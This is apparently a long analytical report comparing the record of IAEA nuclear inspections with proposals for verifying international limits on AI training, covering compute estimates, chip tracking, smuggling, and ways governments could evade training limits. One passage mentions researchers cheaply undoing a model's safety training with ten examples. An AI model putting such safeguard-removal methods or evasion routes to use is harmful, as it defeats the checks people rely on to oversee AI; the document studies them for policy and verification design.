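Baker offers two reasons to think few secrets remain. A government that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and of the ten countries that have built one, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason applies to finished bombs and gives little reason to expect disclosure of programmes that a government abandoned halfway. Disclosure by new leaders can take a long time. Syria's uranium stayed hidden for 19 years after Israel bombed the reactor, and was revealed only after a revolution.

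Iran was the one real test in Baker's account, and it now looks less like a success. Baker wrote that the delay between the activity at Iran's undeclared sites and its discovery was not yet clear. The IAEA has since concluded that the programme behind them lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors therefore confirmed the work about 16 years late, with the help of the stolen archive. The protocol gave them access to the sites but did not identify which sites to inspect.

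Inspectors also missed the Turquzabad warehouse while the protocol applied. Whether this counts as a major failure depends on what Iran stored there, which the agency still doesn't know. The warehouse was probably not a working plant.

Other events since 2023 concern declared material, which had looked like the safest part of the system. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the Iranian material it had been unable to check, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

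Iran had stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, so none of this refutes Baker's narrow claim. But it does make the claim less reassuring, because a state can leave the stronger system when it chooses, and what the state does afterward doesn't count against that system's record.

### What inspectors cover today

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It was responsible for 191 states. In 2024, the most recent year with a published count, over 1,300 places were under inspection.

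The agency's regular budget for 2026 provides €171.4 million for all this and the analysis in Vienna, which is about €0.9 million per state and 39% of the operating budget. The full regular budget is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The secretariat had asked for enough to keep up with prices, but governments cut the proposal by €51 million over two years. Some governments also pay late. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the contributions due for 2025, nearly a third, was still unpaid.

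The agency reaches its full conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country stayed in peaceful use, for far fewer than 191 states. According to the EU (2026), it did so for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. Baker's comparable figure for 2021 is 60 unfinished evaluations out of 132 states. The unfinished share was between 45% and 46% in both years.

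The IAEA can leave a state's evaluation unfinished without accusing it of a violation. Ukraine lost its full conclusion because inspectors cannot reach some of its declared material during the war with Russia. They found no sign of a weapons effort there. In 2024 the IAEA drew no conclusion at all for 15 states that still used the old protocol for countries with very little nuclear material. Three more treaty members had never brought a comprehensive agreement into force.

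These figures measure effort and paperwork. A year with 3,000 checks and no violations could mean that nobody cheated or that the cheating happened where inspectors didn't check. In 1990, Iraq had no recorded violations even though it was running a secret nuclear weapons program.

### Counting inspection clauses across treaties

There are few cases to study, so one option is to compare the nuclear system with other arms control agreements. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database for such comparisons, and two groups used it in 2026 to look for lessons for AI.

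*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties agreed between 1959 and 2015. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, an international body did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. These bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensor networks, at eight or nine times the rate of governments that inspect each other.

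All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors are in two-country treaties, as are all seven that forbid concealment from them. The IAEA relies heavily on national intelligence for first discoveries, but none of the database's multilateral treaties protects the means of gathering that intelligence.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how demanding 31 agreements are. They scored each from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of mechanisms, how far inspectors may go, and whether inspections start automatically or only on request. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average.

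| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.69 |
| New START, its successor | 56.84 |
| 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Wan and his co-authors attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the power and the motive to demand strict checks from the other. The biological weapons ban scored low, despite the great danger, because its negotiators never agreed on how to verify it.

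The scores depend on weights the group chose, which favor the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. An online tool lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking shifts. A more basic limit is that the group scored only the text of agreements. North Korea refused a special inspection, although the right to demand one looks strong on paper. The Iran deal has the fourth-highest score, but it collapsed within a few years of taking effect, while inspectors were reporting compliance.

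A high score may still help with detection. Baker notes that across the three top-scoring treaties there has been only one allegation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after the 1987 treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. But nobody has tested statistically whether more cheating is detected under agreements with higher scores, and with so few known violations, such a test would have little data.

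### Members compared with non-members

Most statistical research has examined the broader question of whether joining the NPT makes a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces a list of 13 studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

The disagreement arises partly because researchers often have to guess when a secret programme started and ended, and partly because so few countries have succeeded that reclassifying one or two can change the answer. The delays calculated above halve if three starting dates are changed, and larger studies have the same weakness.

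Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt, in a 2016 article. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty, given its other characteristics. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) that looked alike in the model except that one country had joined and the other had not, and ran a regression on the matched sample. A country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

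The difference is nearly sixfold. For it to disappear, some factor missing from the model would have to affect both membership and the pursuit of weapons quite strongly. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that such a factor would have to be very large to reverse their result.

An obvious candidate is a government's private wish for a bomb, which could easily be that strong and which governments have every reason to hide. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any method can fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons countries had for joining. That assessment seems right, so the study should raise confidence that the treaty restrained some members, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

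It also measures treaty membership as a whole. A country that joins makes a public promise, gets access to nuclear trade, risks penalties if it cheats and accepts inspectors, all at about the same time. Supporters of the treaty think it works partly by giving members better information about each other and partly through domestic politics. Inspections provide some of that information, but their contribution cannot be isolated from the 6.65% and 1.14% figures.

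### Aid and sanctions

The treaty's bargain includes help with civilian nuclear technology, which may work against the treaty's purpose. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving fuel-cycle assistance from the IAEA, the most widely available source of nuclear aid, were more likely to pursue weapons. They found no detectable effect from other kinds of IAEA aid, such as medical or farming projects.

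The pattern is plausible, since a bomb programme needs fuel-cycle skills. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with those skills, so the aid may be a result of that wish rather than its cause. Hymans (2011) challenges the usual view more directly, arguing that civilian cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. If he is right, aid made some of the countries that tried to build a bomb less able to do so.

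Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of sanctions for getting caught deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. According to Miller, countries that depended on the United States have mostly not started programmes since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible. He considers the poor record of sanctions against programmes already under way misleading, because the governments that went ahead were isolated and had the least to lose. He supports this with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

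In the deterrence formula, a high expected loss deters countries before anyone has to impose it. Miller's argument fits Taiwan's quick compliance in 1988 and North Korea's defiance. It is also hard to disprove, because the successes are countries that did not pursue nuclear weapons, and they may have had other reasons not to.

### The programmes that are missing from the data

Governments choose whether to join the treaty, and many that joined probably never wanted a bomb. CSIS distinguishes these from governments that wanted one but gave up the idea under pressure, and from governments that came to regret joining after their leadership changed. Only the last two groups are restrained, but all three look the same in the data because each has an interest in appearing innocent.

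The early membership list suggests that this sorting was strong. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* names six countries with active weapons programmes that declined to join the treaty: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. If the states that most want weapons stay out, members will look restrained even if the treaty has no effect. But when a government stays out because it fears inspectors, that is also evidence that inspections matter, as Israel's refusal suggests.

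Undetected programmes distort the comparison further, because researchers record a country with a well-hidden programme as having none. Treaty members have more reason to hide a programme than non-members, which may not be breaking any commitment, so this error probably makes members look better than they are. Researchers recorded Egypt and South Korea as clean for years, though both were hiding small-scale nuclear work.

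Programmes that never began because of inspections bias the record in the opposite direction, making inspections look less effective than they are. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* describes the debate as partly about "dogs that didn't bark". If a leader drops the idea of building a plant after an adviser warns that inspectors would find it, there is no violation to count and perhaps no written record of the decision. If inspections deterred every such leader, they would never detect a violation, and a critic could call them useless.

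In mid-2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA (2025). If each had the 1.14% yearly chance of pursuing weapons that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for members in general, then by a rough calculation one or two of them would be doing so at any given time. None is publicly known to be. That is equally consistent with the protocol deterring them, with only innocent states accepting it, and with one or two not having been found.

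Old forecasts offer another comparison because they show how far people expected nuclear weapons to spread without the treaty. In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Six countries have built bombs since then and one of them, South Africa, gave them up, which leaves nine, three fewer than predicted. That difference is small and took six decades to establish. Inspections cannot account for all of it, since the department had also listed cost, lack of military need and moral pressure as reasons why countries might hold back.

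Documents and interviews from inside weapons programmes are better evidence of deterrence than any of these rates. Iraqi officials said they avoided foreign help because they feared discovery, and Eshkol told colleagues he was afraid American visitors would expose him. Both governments continued their programmes, which is why people later questioned officials or searched their files. Historians have far less evidence about governments that briefly considered a bomb and decided against it.

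## How AI chips and training differ from uranium and bombs

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI internationally. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, recommends the agency's way of verifying treaties. The nuclear record is good evidence about such proposals only if AI chips and training share the features that made it possible to inspect uranium and plutonium.

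### Six properties compared

| Property | Bomb material | AI chips and models | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Uranium mines in many countries, few enrichment and reprocessing plants | A handful of factories for almost all advanced chips | AI, for new chips |
| Physical traces | Radiation, and particles that last for years | Buildings, heat and power use, but nothing lasting to sample | Nuclear |
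| Permitted or forbidden use | Inspectors can measure enrichment | The same chips serve both uses | Nuclear |
| Sites | Over 1,300 places under inspection | Most capacity in a few large data centres, plus many small clusters | AI, for the largest runs |
| Time from violation to harm | About a week to a year to turn material into bomb parts | Days to months of training, then immediate use | Neither |
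| Reversal | Inspectors can count and remove the material | Inspectors can remove chips but cannot confirm that every copy of a model is gone | Nuclear |

The factories that make advanced chips depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

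Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no "excludable" input, one that a few suppliers can deny to everyone else, as they can with enriched uranium. As evidence that chips don't qualify, they cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and they think Chinese firms could eventually match foreign manufacturers. Ansari does count chips as excludable in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but warns that chip manufacturing, now concentrated, may spread before anyone can take advantage of that. Building meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

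Chip smuggling is substantial. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia, which would be 75,000 to 100,000 chips at roughly $30,000 to $40,000 each.

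This shows that chips get past export controls, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would fail, because no agency tracks chips after they are sold the way the IAEA tracks uranium. An agency that started now would first have to find out how many chips each country already had. Inspectors faced the same problem with plutonium in North Korea and uranium in South Africa.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so an agreement between the two could cover most of it. But inspectors would need to watch more than the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the top five developers together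 probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Computing leaves much weaker physical evidence than uranium does. Inspectors found enriched particles at Iran's Kalaye workshop even after Iran had rebuilt it, whereas a finished training run leaves no residue to sample. The evidence is in records such as power bills, network logs and hours of chip use, many of which cloud companies already keep for billing. Inspectors used similar records to work out how much uranium South Africa had enriched, but they needed a government willing to hand them over.

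Satellites can show data halls, cooling towers, substations and backup generators, but not the chips inside. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. Power use is also ambiguous, since climate models and financial simulations can keep large computers just as busy. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. Software that analyses power and network data has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise training.

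An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%. The same AI chip can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or forecast the weather, so an inspector has to find out what it is computing. But the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was also less clear than critics of the analogy sometimes suggest. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line was. India, for example, called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Governments would also have to negotiate where to set a limit on training compute.

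The most serious difference is that people can copy a trained model. Aircraft and a ship carried away Libya's centrifuge equipment, and inspectors could account for the uranium from South Africa's bombs. In the leading openly released models, the weights (the numbers that training sets) take up about a terabyte, which fits on one small drive. Training also leaves many copies on different chips and in saved checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and adds that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who found diverted plutonium late could still remove it, but they would have to detect a forbidden training run before it finished.

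### A run of 10^26 operations

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses chips that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they work at 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

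The run then needs 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so together they draw about 45 megawatts.

The biggest runs are now much larger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest figure in Epoch AI's database, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. Chips have also improved. Nvidia's Blackwell generation does roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and draws about 2 kilowatts per chip on the same basis.

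| Run | Chip | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | H100 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^26 operations | Blackwell | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 9.4 × 10^26 operations | H100 | 302,000 | 420 MW |
| 9.4 × 10^26 operations | Blackwell | 121,000 | 240 MW |

A run like GPT-6 Astra's needs a large industrial site, which would be hard to hide from satellites. The smaller 10^26 FLOP run falls below the range the satellite study focuses on. A cheat could use even fewer chips and less power by training for longer. About 7,900 H100s drawing 11 MW would finish the run in a year.

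A government with more chips could finish very quickly. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At 40% use, it could complete the 10^26 run in about four days and the larger one in 39. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, which would be far too slow to catch the 10^26 run there.

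Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to enforce a limit. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* says that Epoch AI's best-documented figures may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. Even with the smaller error, a run estimated at 10^26 operations could have used between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26.

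### The same capability on fewer chips

The IAEA's plutonium threshold has stayed at 8 kg for decades, and even critics who call it too high want to lower it only to 1 kg. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find better ways to train.

The compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that training becomes about 1.6 times as efficient each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10, from individual estimates between 2 and 400, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60, which would halve the necessary compute every two months.

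Starting from 32,000 H100s, these rates would reduce the number needed to reach the same capability in 90 days as follows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 20,000 chips | 12,600 chips |
| 3 times | 10,700 chips | 3,600 chips |
| 10 times | 3,200 chips | 320 chips |
| 60 times | 540 chips | 9 chips |

If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, it falls eightfold in less than two years. That drop is as large as the gap between the IAEA's plutonium threshold and the lower one its critics want. After five years, about 130 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to look for them in ordinary office buildings.

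The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest holds the model's size and training data fixed. The highest tracks the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given level of capability, and it depends on subjective judgements about how to weight the different levels. The second measure is more relevant to inspectors, because someone evading the limits can use any method that works, including better data.

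Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations whose benefits depend on scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Limiting large training runs might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the limit obsolete, but a cheater could still use any method already published.

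Nuclear technology has become harder to spot too. Centrifuges need far less electricity than the electromagnetic separators at Iraq's Al Tarmiya plant, where the oversized power supply made inspectors suspicious. But a bomb needs just as much uranium-235 when centrifuges enrich it, so inspectors can keep looking for the uranium.

### Ways to break a limit on training

A developer could disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work at a declared data centre. Inspectors could compare the site's total capacity with the work the operator reported, much as they compare what enters and leaves a nuclear plant. But small percentage errors matter at a large site, as they do in reprocessing. The 700,000-chip data centre would do nearly 9 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40% use. If inspectors could not account for 1.1% of those operations, they could miss a run of 10^26 operations.

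A hidden data centre is like an undeclared nuclear facility, which is the kind of violation inspectors have been worst at finding. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. A hidden site would still need power, cooling and skilled staff, which intelligence agencies could look for.

A developer might also spread a training run over many clusters, each small enough to be legal. Daley distinguishes this from hiding a cluster, because inspectors might see every cluster and still not realise that they were all training the same model.

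AI progress that needs little compute resembles weapon design work done without nuclear material, which safeguards barely cover. It is a worse problem for inspectors, because a better bomb design still needs kilograms of plutonium, while a better algorithm reduces the number of chips a developer has to hide. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem.

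Altering a finished model can be even cheaper. In an experiment Gomes describes, researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of leading researchers and interviewing them about their work, but that would help much less if AI systems took over the research.

The equivalent of nuclear breakout would be a government openly abandoning the agreement. If it had lawfully built large data centres, it could expel the monitors and start a forbidden run the same day. The violation would be obvious, but with 700,000 chips the government would finish a 10^26 run within a week. As with Iran's uranium, the time available to respond would depend on how many chips the country had been allowed to accumulate.

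### What Baker thinks preparation can fix

Baker is cautiously optimistic about agreements on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, if the chips have built-in features that help inspectors check their use. Baker takes the main objections that governments raised in nuclear negotiations and asks whether they would be harder to overcome for AI.

On secrecy, Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors could count a missile's warheads by looking at its open front end, where a soft cover hid their design. Data centre inspectors would need similar ways to check chips without learning what a company or army was using them for.

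Inspecting data centres appears affordable by Baker's rough calculations. It would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less, if ordinary consumer chips could not substitute for those in data centres. Developing and making the chip features would cost extra.

Baker suggests that governments deal with the lack of legal authority by setting up a limited system for AI and strengthening it when they become more worried, much as the IAEA's powers grew in stages. For this to work, the first agreement would have to be easy to amend. The IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that each country had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

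Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear agreement worked despite a similar or greater one. This is persuasive for each difficulty separately, but the agreement that worked may be a different one each time. The Americans and Soviets, as near equals, disclosed their bases and inspected each other, while the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might need both the superpowers' openness about military sites and the IAEA's coverage of civilian industry.

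Baker's conclusion also depends on preparations that are far from complete. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed.

### Borrowing one tool at a time

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools one by one, considering how complex an AI version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. The paper takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

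Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies gets a medium rating because it depends on their goodwill. A full list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because a central body would need the power to demand it.

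These ratings measure feasibility, and the least feasible of the three tools would probably be the most valuable. Without an inventory of chips, inspectors could not tell whether any were missing. Public information can still reveal work that a government has not thought to hide, as when IAEA analysts discovered Egypt's unreported experiments through papers by Egyptian officials.

Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, and many of those are the newest leading models. Voluntary reporting by AI companies is therefore weakest for the models inspectors would most want to know about.

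### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

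Coe and Vaynman's theory already describes this conflict between assurance and secrecy. Daley adds that doubts about compliance and fear of spying can increase each other. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis helps monitors detect violations, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same data, including data they collected years earlier.

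The nuclear test-ban debate shows how opponents can use technical doubts against an agreement. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret. The method was real, but physics alone could not determine how much risk of secret tests was acceptable.

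Daley recommends systems that let the inspected country check exactly what information leaves its sites, and joint tests before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods for verifying the nuclear test ban, a pace that would be much too slow for AI.

The feedback loop is plausible but not inevitable. The covers used under New START hid the design of warheads but still let inspectors count them, so a good method can improve both assurance and secrecy. Daley acknowledges that researchers have reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Governments have not yet tried it on that scale.

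### Facts and politics in the dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Some critics object more to the institution than to monitoring chips. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so they prefer standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also point out that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the advantage from AI grows gradually with performance.

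Verification could still work despite this difference, because a modest chance of detection may deter a small violation if it brings only a small advantage. But Horowitz and Kahn accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give one country a lasting lead, and the temptation to cheat would then be much greater.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that private companies lead AI development, while governments control nuclear weapons, and that many AI techniques are easy to copy once someone has paid to develop them. But McNamara thinks that governments could track chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium, and that a treaty could stigmatise especially dangerous kinds of AI.

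Critics of the analogy can also overstate the success of nuclear inspections. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls IAEA safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq, but inspectors also missed secret nuclear sites in Iran, Libya and Syria.

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Better records of chip sales would show how many chips escape control, and tests could measure how much the data from monitoring reveals. Both sides are partly right about chip supply, because a few factories still make nearly all advanced chips, but smugglers have apparently moved enough of them for a very large training run. The speed of algorithmic progress matters even more. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.6 each year, limits on large runs could stay useful for a long time, but at a factor of 60 they would be nearly useless within two years.

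The dispute over China's intentions is political. NIPP (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It expects that American companies would mostly obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It compares this expected cheating to Germany's behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

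More accurate chip counts would not show whether Beijing intends to cheat. But if it does, its intent is a reason to demand strong verification as well as to distrust an agreement. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspections. The nuclear treaties with the most extensive checks between Washington and Moscow have a much better record, with only one allegation of serious secret cheating.

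## Proposed checks on AI training, set against the nuclear failures

No international agreement limits AI training yet, so proposals for checking one rest on designs and small experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what the operator claimed and that it obeyed the rules. They must also confirm that nobody did undeclared computing, at a known data centre or a hidden one. Nuclear inspectors had working methods for checking declared activity decades before they could attempt to rule out undeclared activity.

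Baker, who also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear treaties, and his co-authors consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. That limit keeps inspectors out of ordinary computing, but the checks would miss any capability that developers learn to reach with a few hundred chips.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and his co-authors propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. The last column of the table is an inference from the nuclear cases.

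| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | Would it survive the expulsion of inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the other side distrusts | No |
| Network taps | Added devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | No |
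| Analogue sensors | Meters record signals such as power use, to check that declared work adds up to the site's total | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Partly |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well | No |
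| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries find the results hard to check | Yes |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that the six are largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 98%. But a government that expels inspectors removes most of the layers at once. With only whistleblowers and intelligence left, the chance falls to 75%. Even those two overlap, because agencies often learn about secret sites from insiders, as the CIA did in Taiwan.

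The layers also differ in how soon they could start. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need relatively little preparation, but inspected states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced a good deal. The checks available now are therefore mostly the ones that first exposed most of the nuclear cases. Those discoveries were slow, with a median delay of 12 years for the ten hidden efforts under full inspection, while a large training run takes a few months.

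Insiders might expose secret AI projects more reliably than they exposed nuclear ones if many people have to know about them. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 22%, and with 500 it is 92%. These estimates are too optimistic for a project run by a determined government, which can choose loyal staff, threaten them and tell most of them very little. Mordechai Vanunu revealed Dimona's plutonium plant about twenty years after it began operating. AI agents that take over engineering tasks would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

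### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, which is easier to monitor.

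Inspectors would count new chips as they leave the factory, or visit data centres to count the chips already there. They would then install cameras to check that the chips stay in place. If governments let inspectors in, this work could start immediately, whereas most of the other mechanisms in the MIRI report need years of research.

A chip could also help prove its own location. Servers at known places would send it signals and time its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The timing could show that a chip had left the region where it was supposed to be, though it would not identify the building. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so the method probably needs better-protected chips.

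Tracking chips addresses the failure in Iraq better than any other part of these plans. Iraq could build prototype enrichment machines at home, whereas very few countries could make advanced AI chips in secret. But a count that starts at the factory misses chips already in use. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and worked together, they could finish a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about two months. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes such a run much harder to organise.

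The most detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released on 9 July 2026 (Larsen, 2026, *Plan A*). It would keep chips at audited sites. A short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the share of chips tracked at 98.5%. It also reports that the verification tools would take one or two years to develop, and that the plan assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible.

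If the world had computing power equal to 20 million H100s and 98.5% of it were tracked, the untracked 1.5% would equal 300,000 H100s, about as many as GPT-6 Astra's run would need for 90 days. Those chips could train a leading model if one government held them all, but they would pose little danger if they were spread among thousands of owners. Negotiators would therefore need an estimate of the most untracked chips any one government could control, which a worldwide percentage does not provide.

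The chance of finding a project that uses untracked chips depends on the project's size and on whether it is in one place, so it cannot be inferred from the share of chips tracked. In a single data centre, 300,000 H100s would draw about 420 megawatts, and analysts already follow much smaller sites by satellite without needing anyone's permission. But as with secret nuclear plants, they cannot tell from the sites they have found how many they missed. Baker and colleagues describe satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers, and rate the effectiveness of national intelligence as unclear. Any single estimate of the probability of finding a covert project would therefore depend heavily on guesses about the project's size, secrecy and staff.

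### Re-running a random sample

Tracking shows where chips are, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a way for two governments to check this when neither trusts the other's chips, software or companies.

Simple devices on the data centre's cables would record the traffic. The other government would receive only a hash of each stretch of traffic, a short code that identifies the contents without revealing them. The operator would keep the full records. Later the other government would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to put the matching records into a sealed computer on the site. That computer would re-run the work and give an agreed answer, such as that a permitted model had produced the output. An operator who altered a record afterwards would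 be caught, because the record would no longer match its hash.

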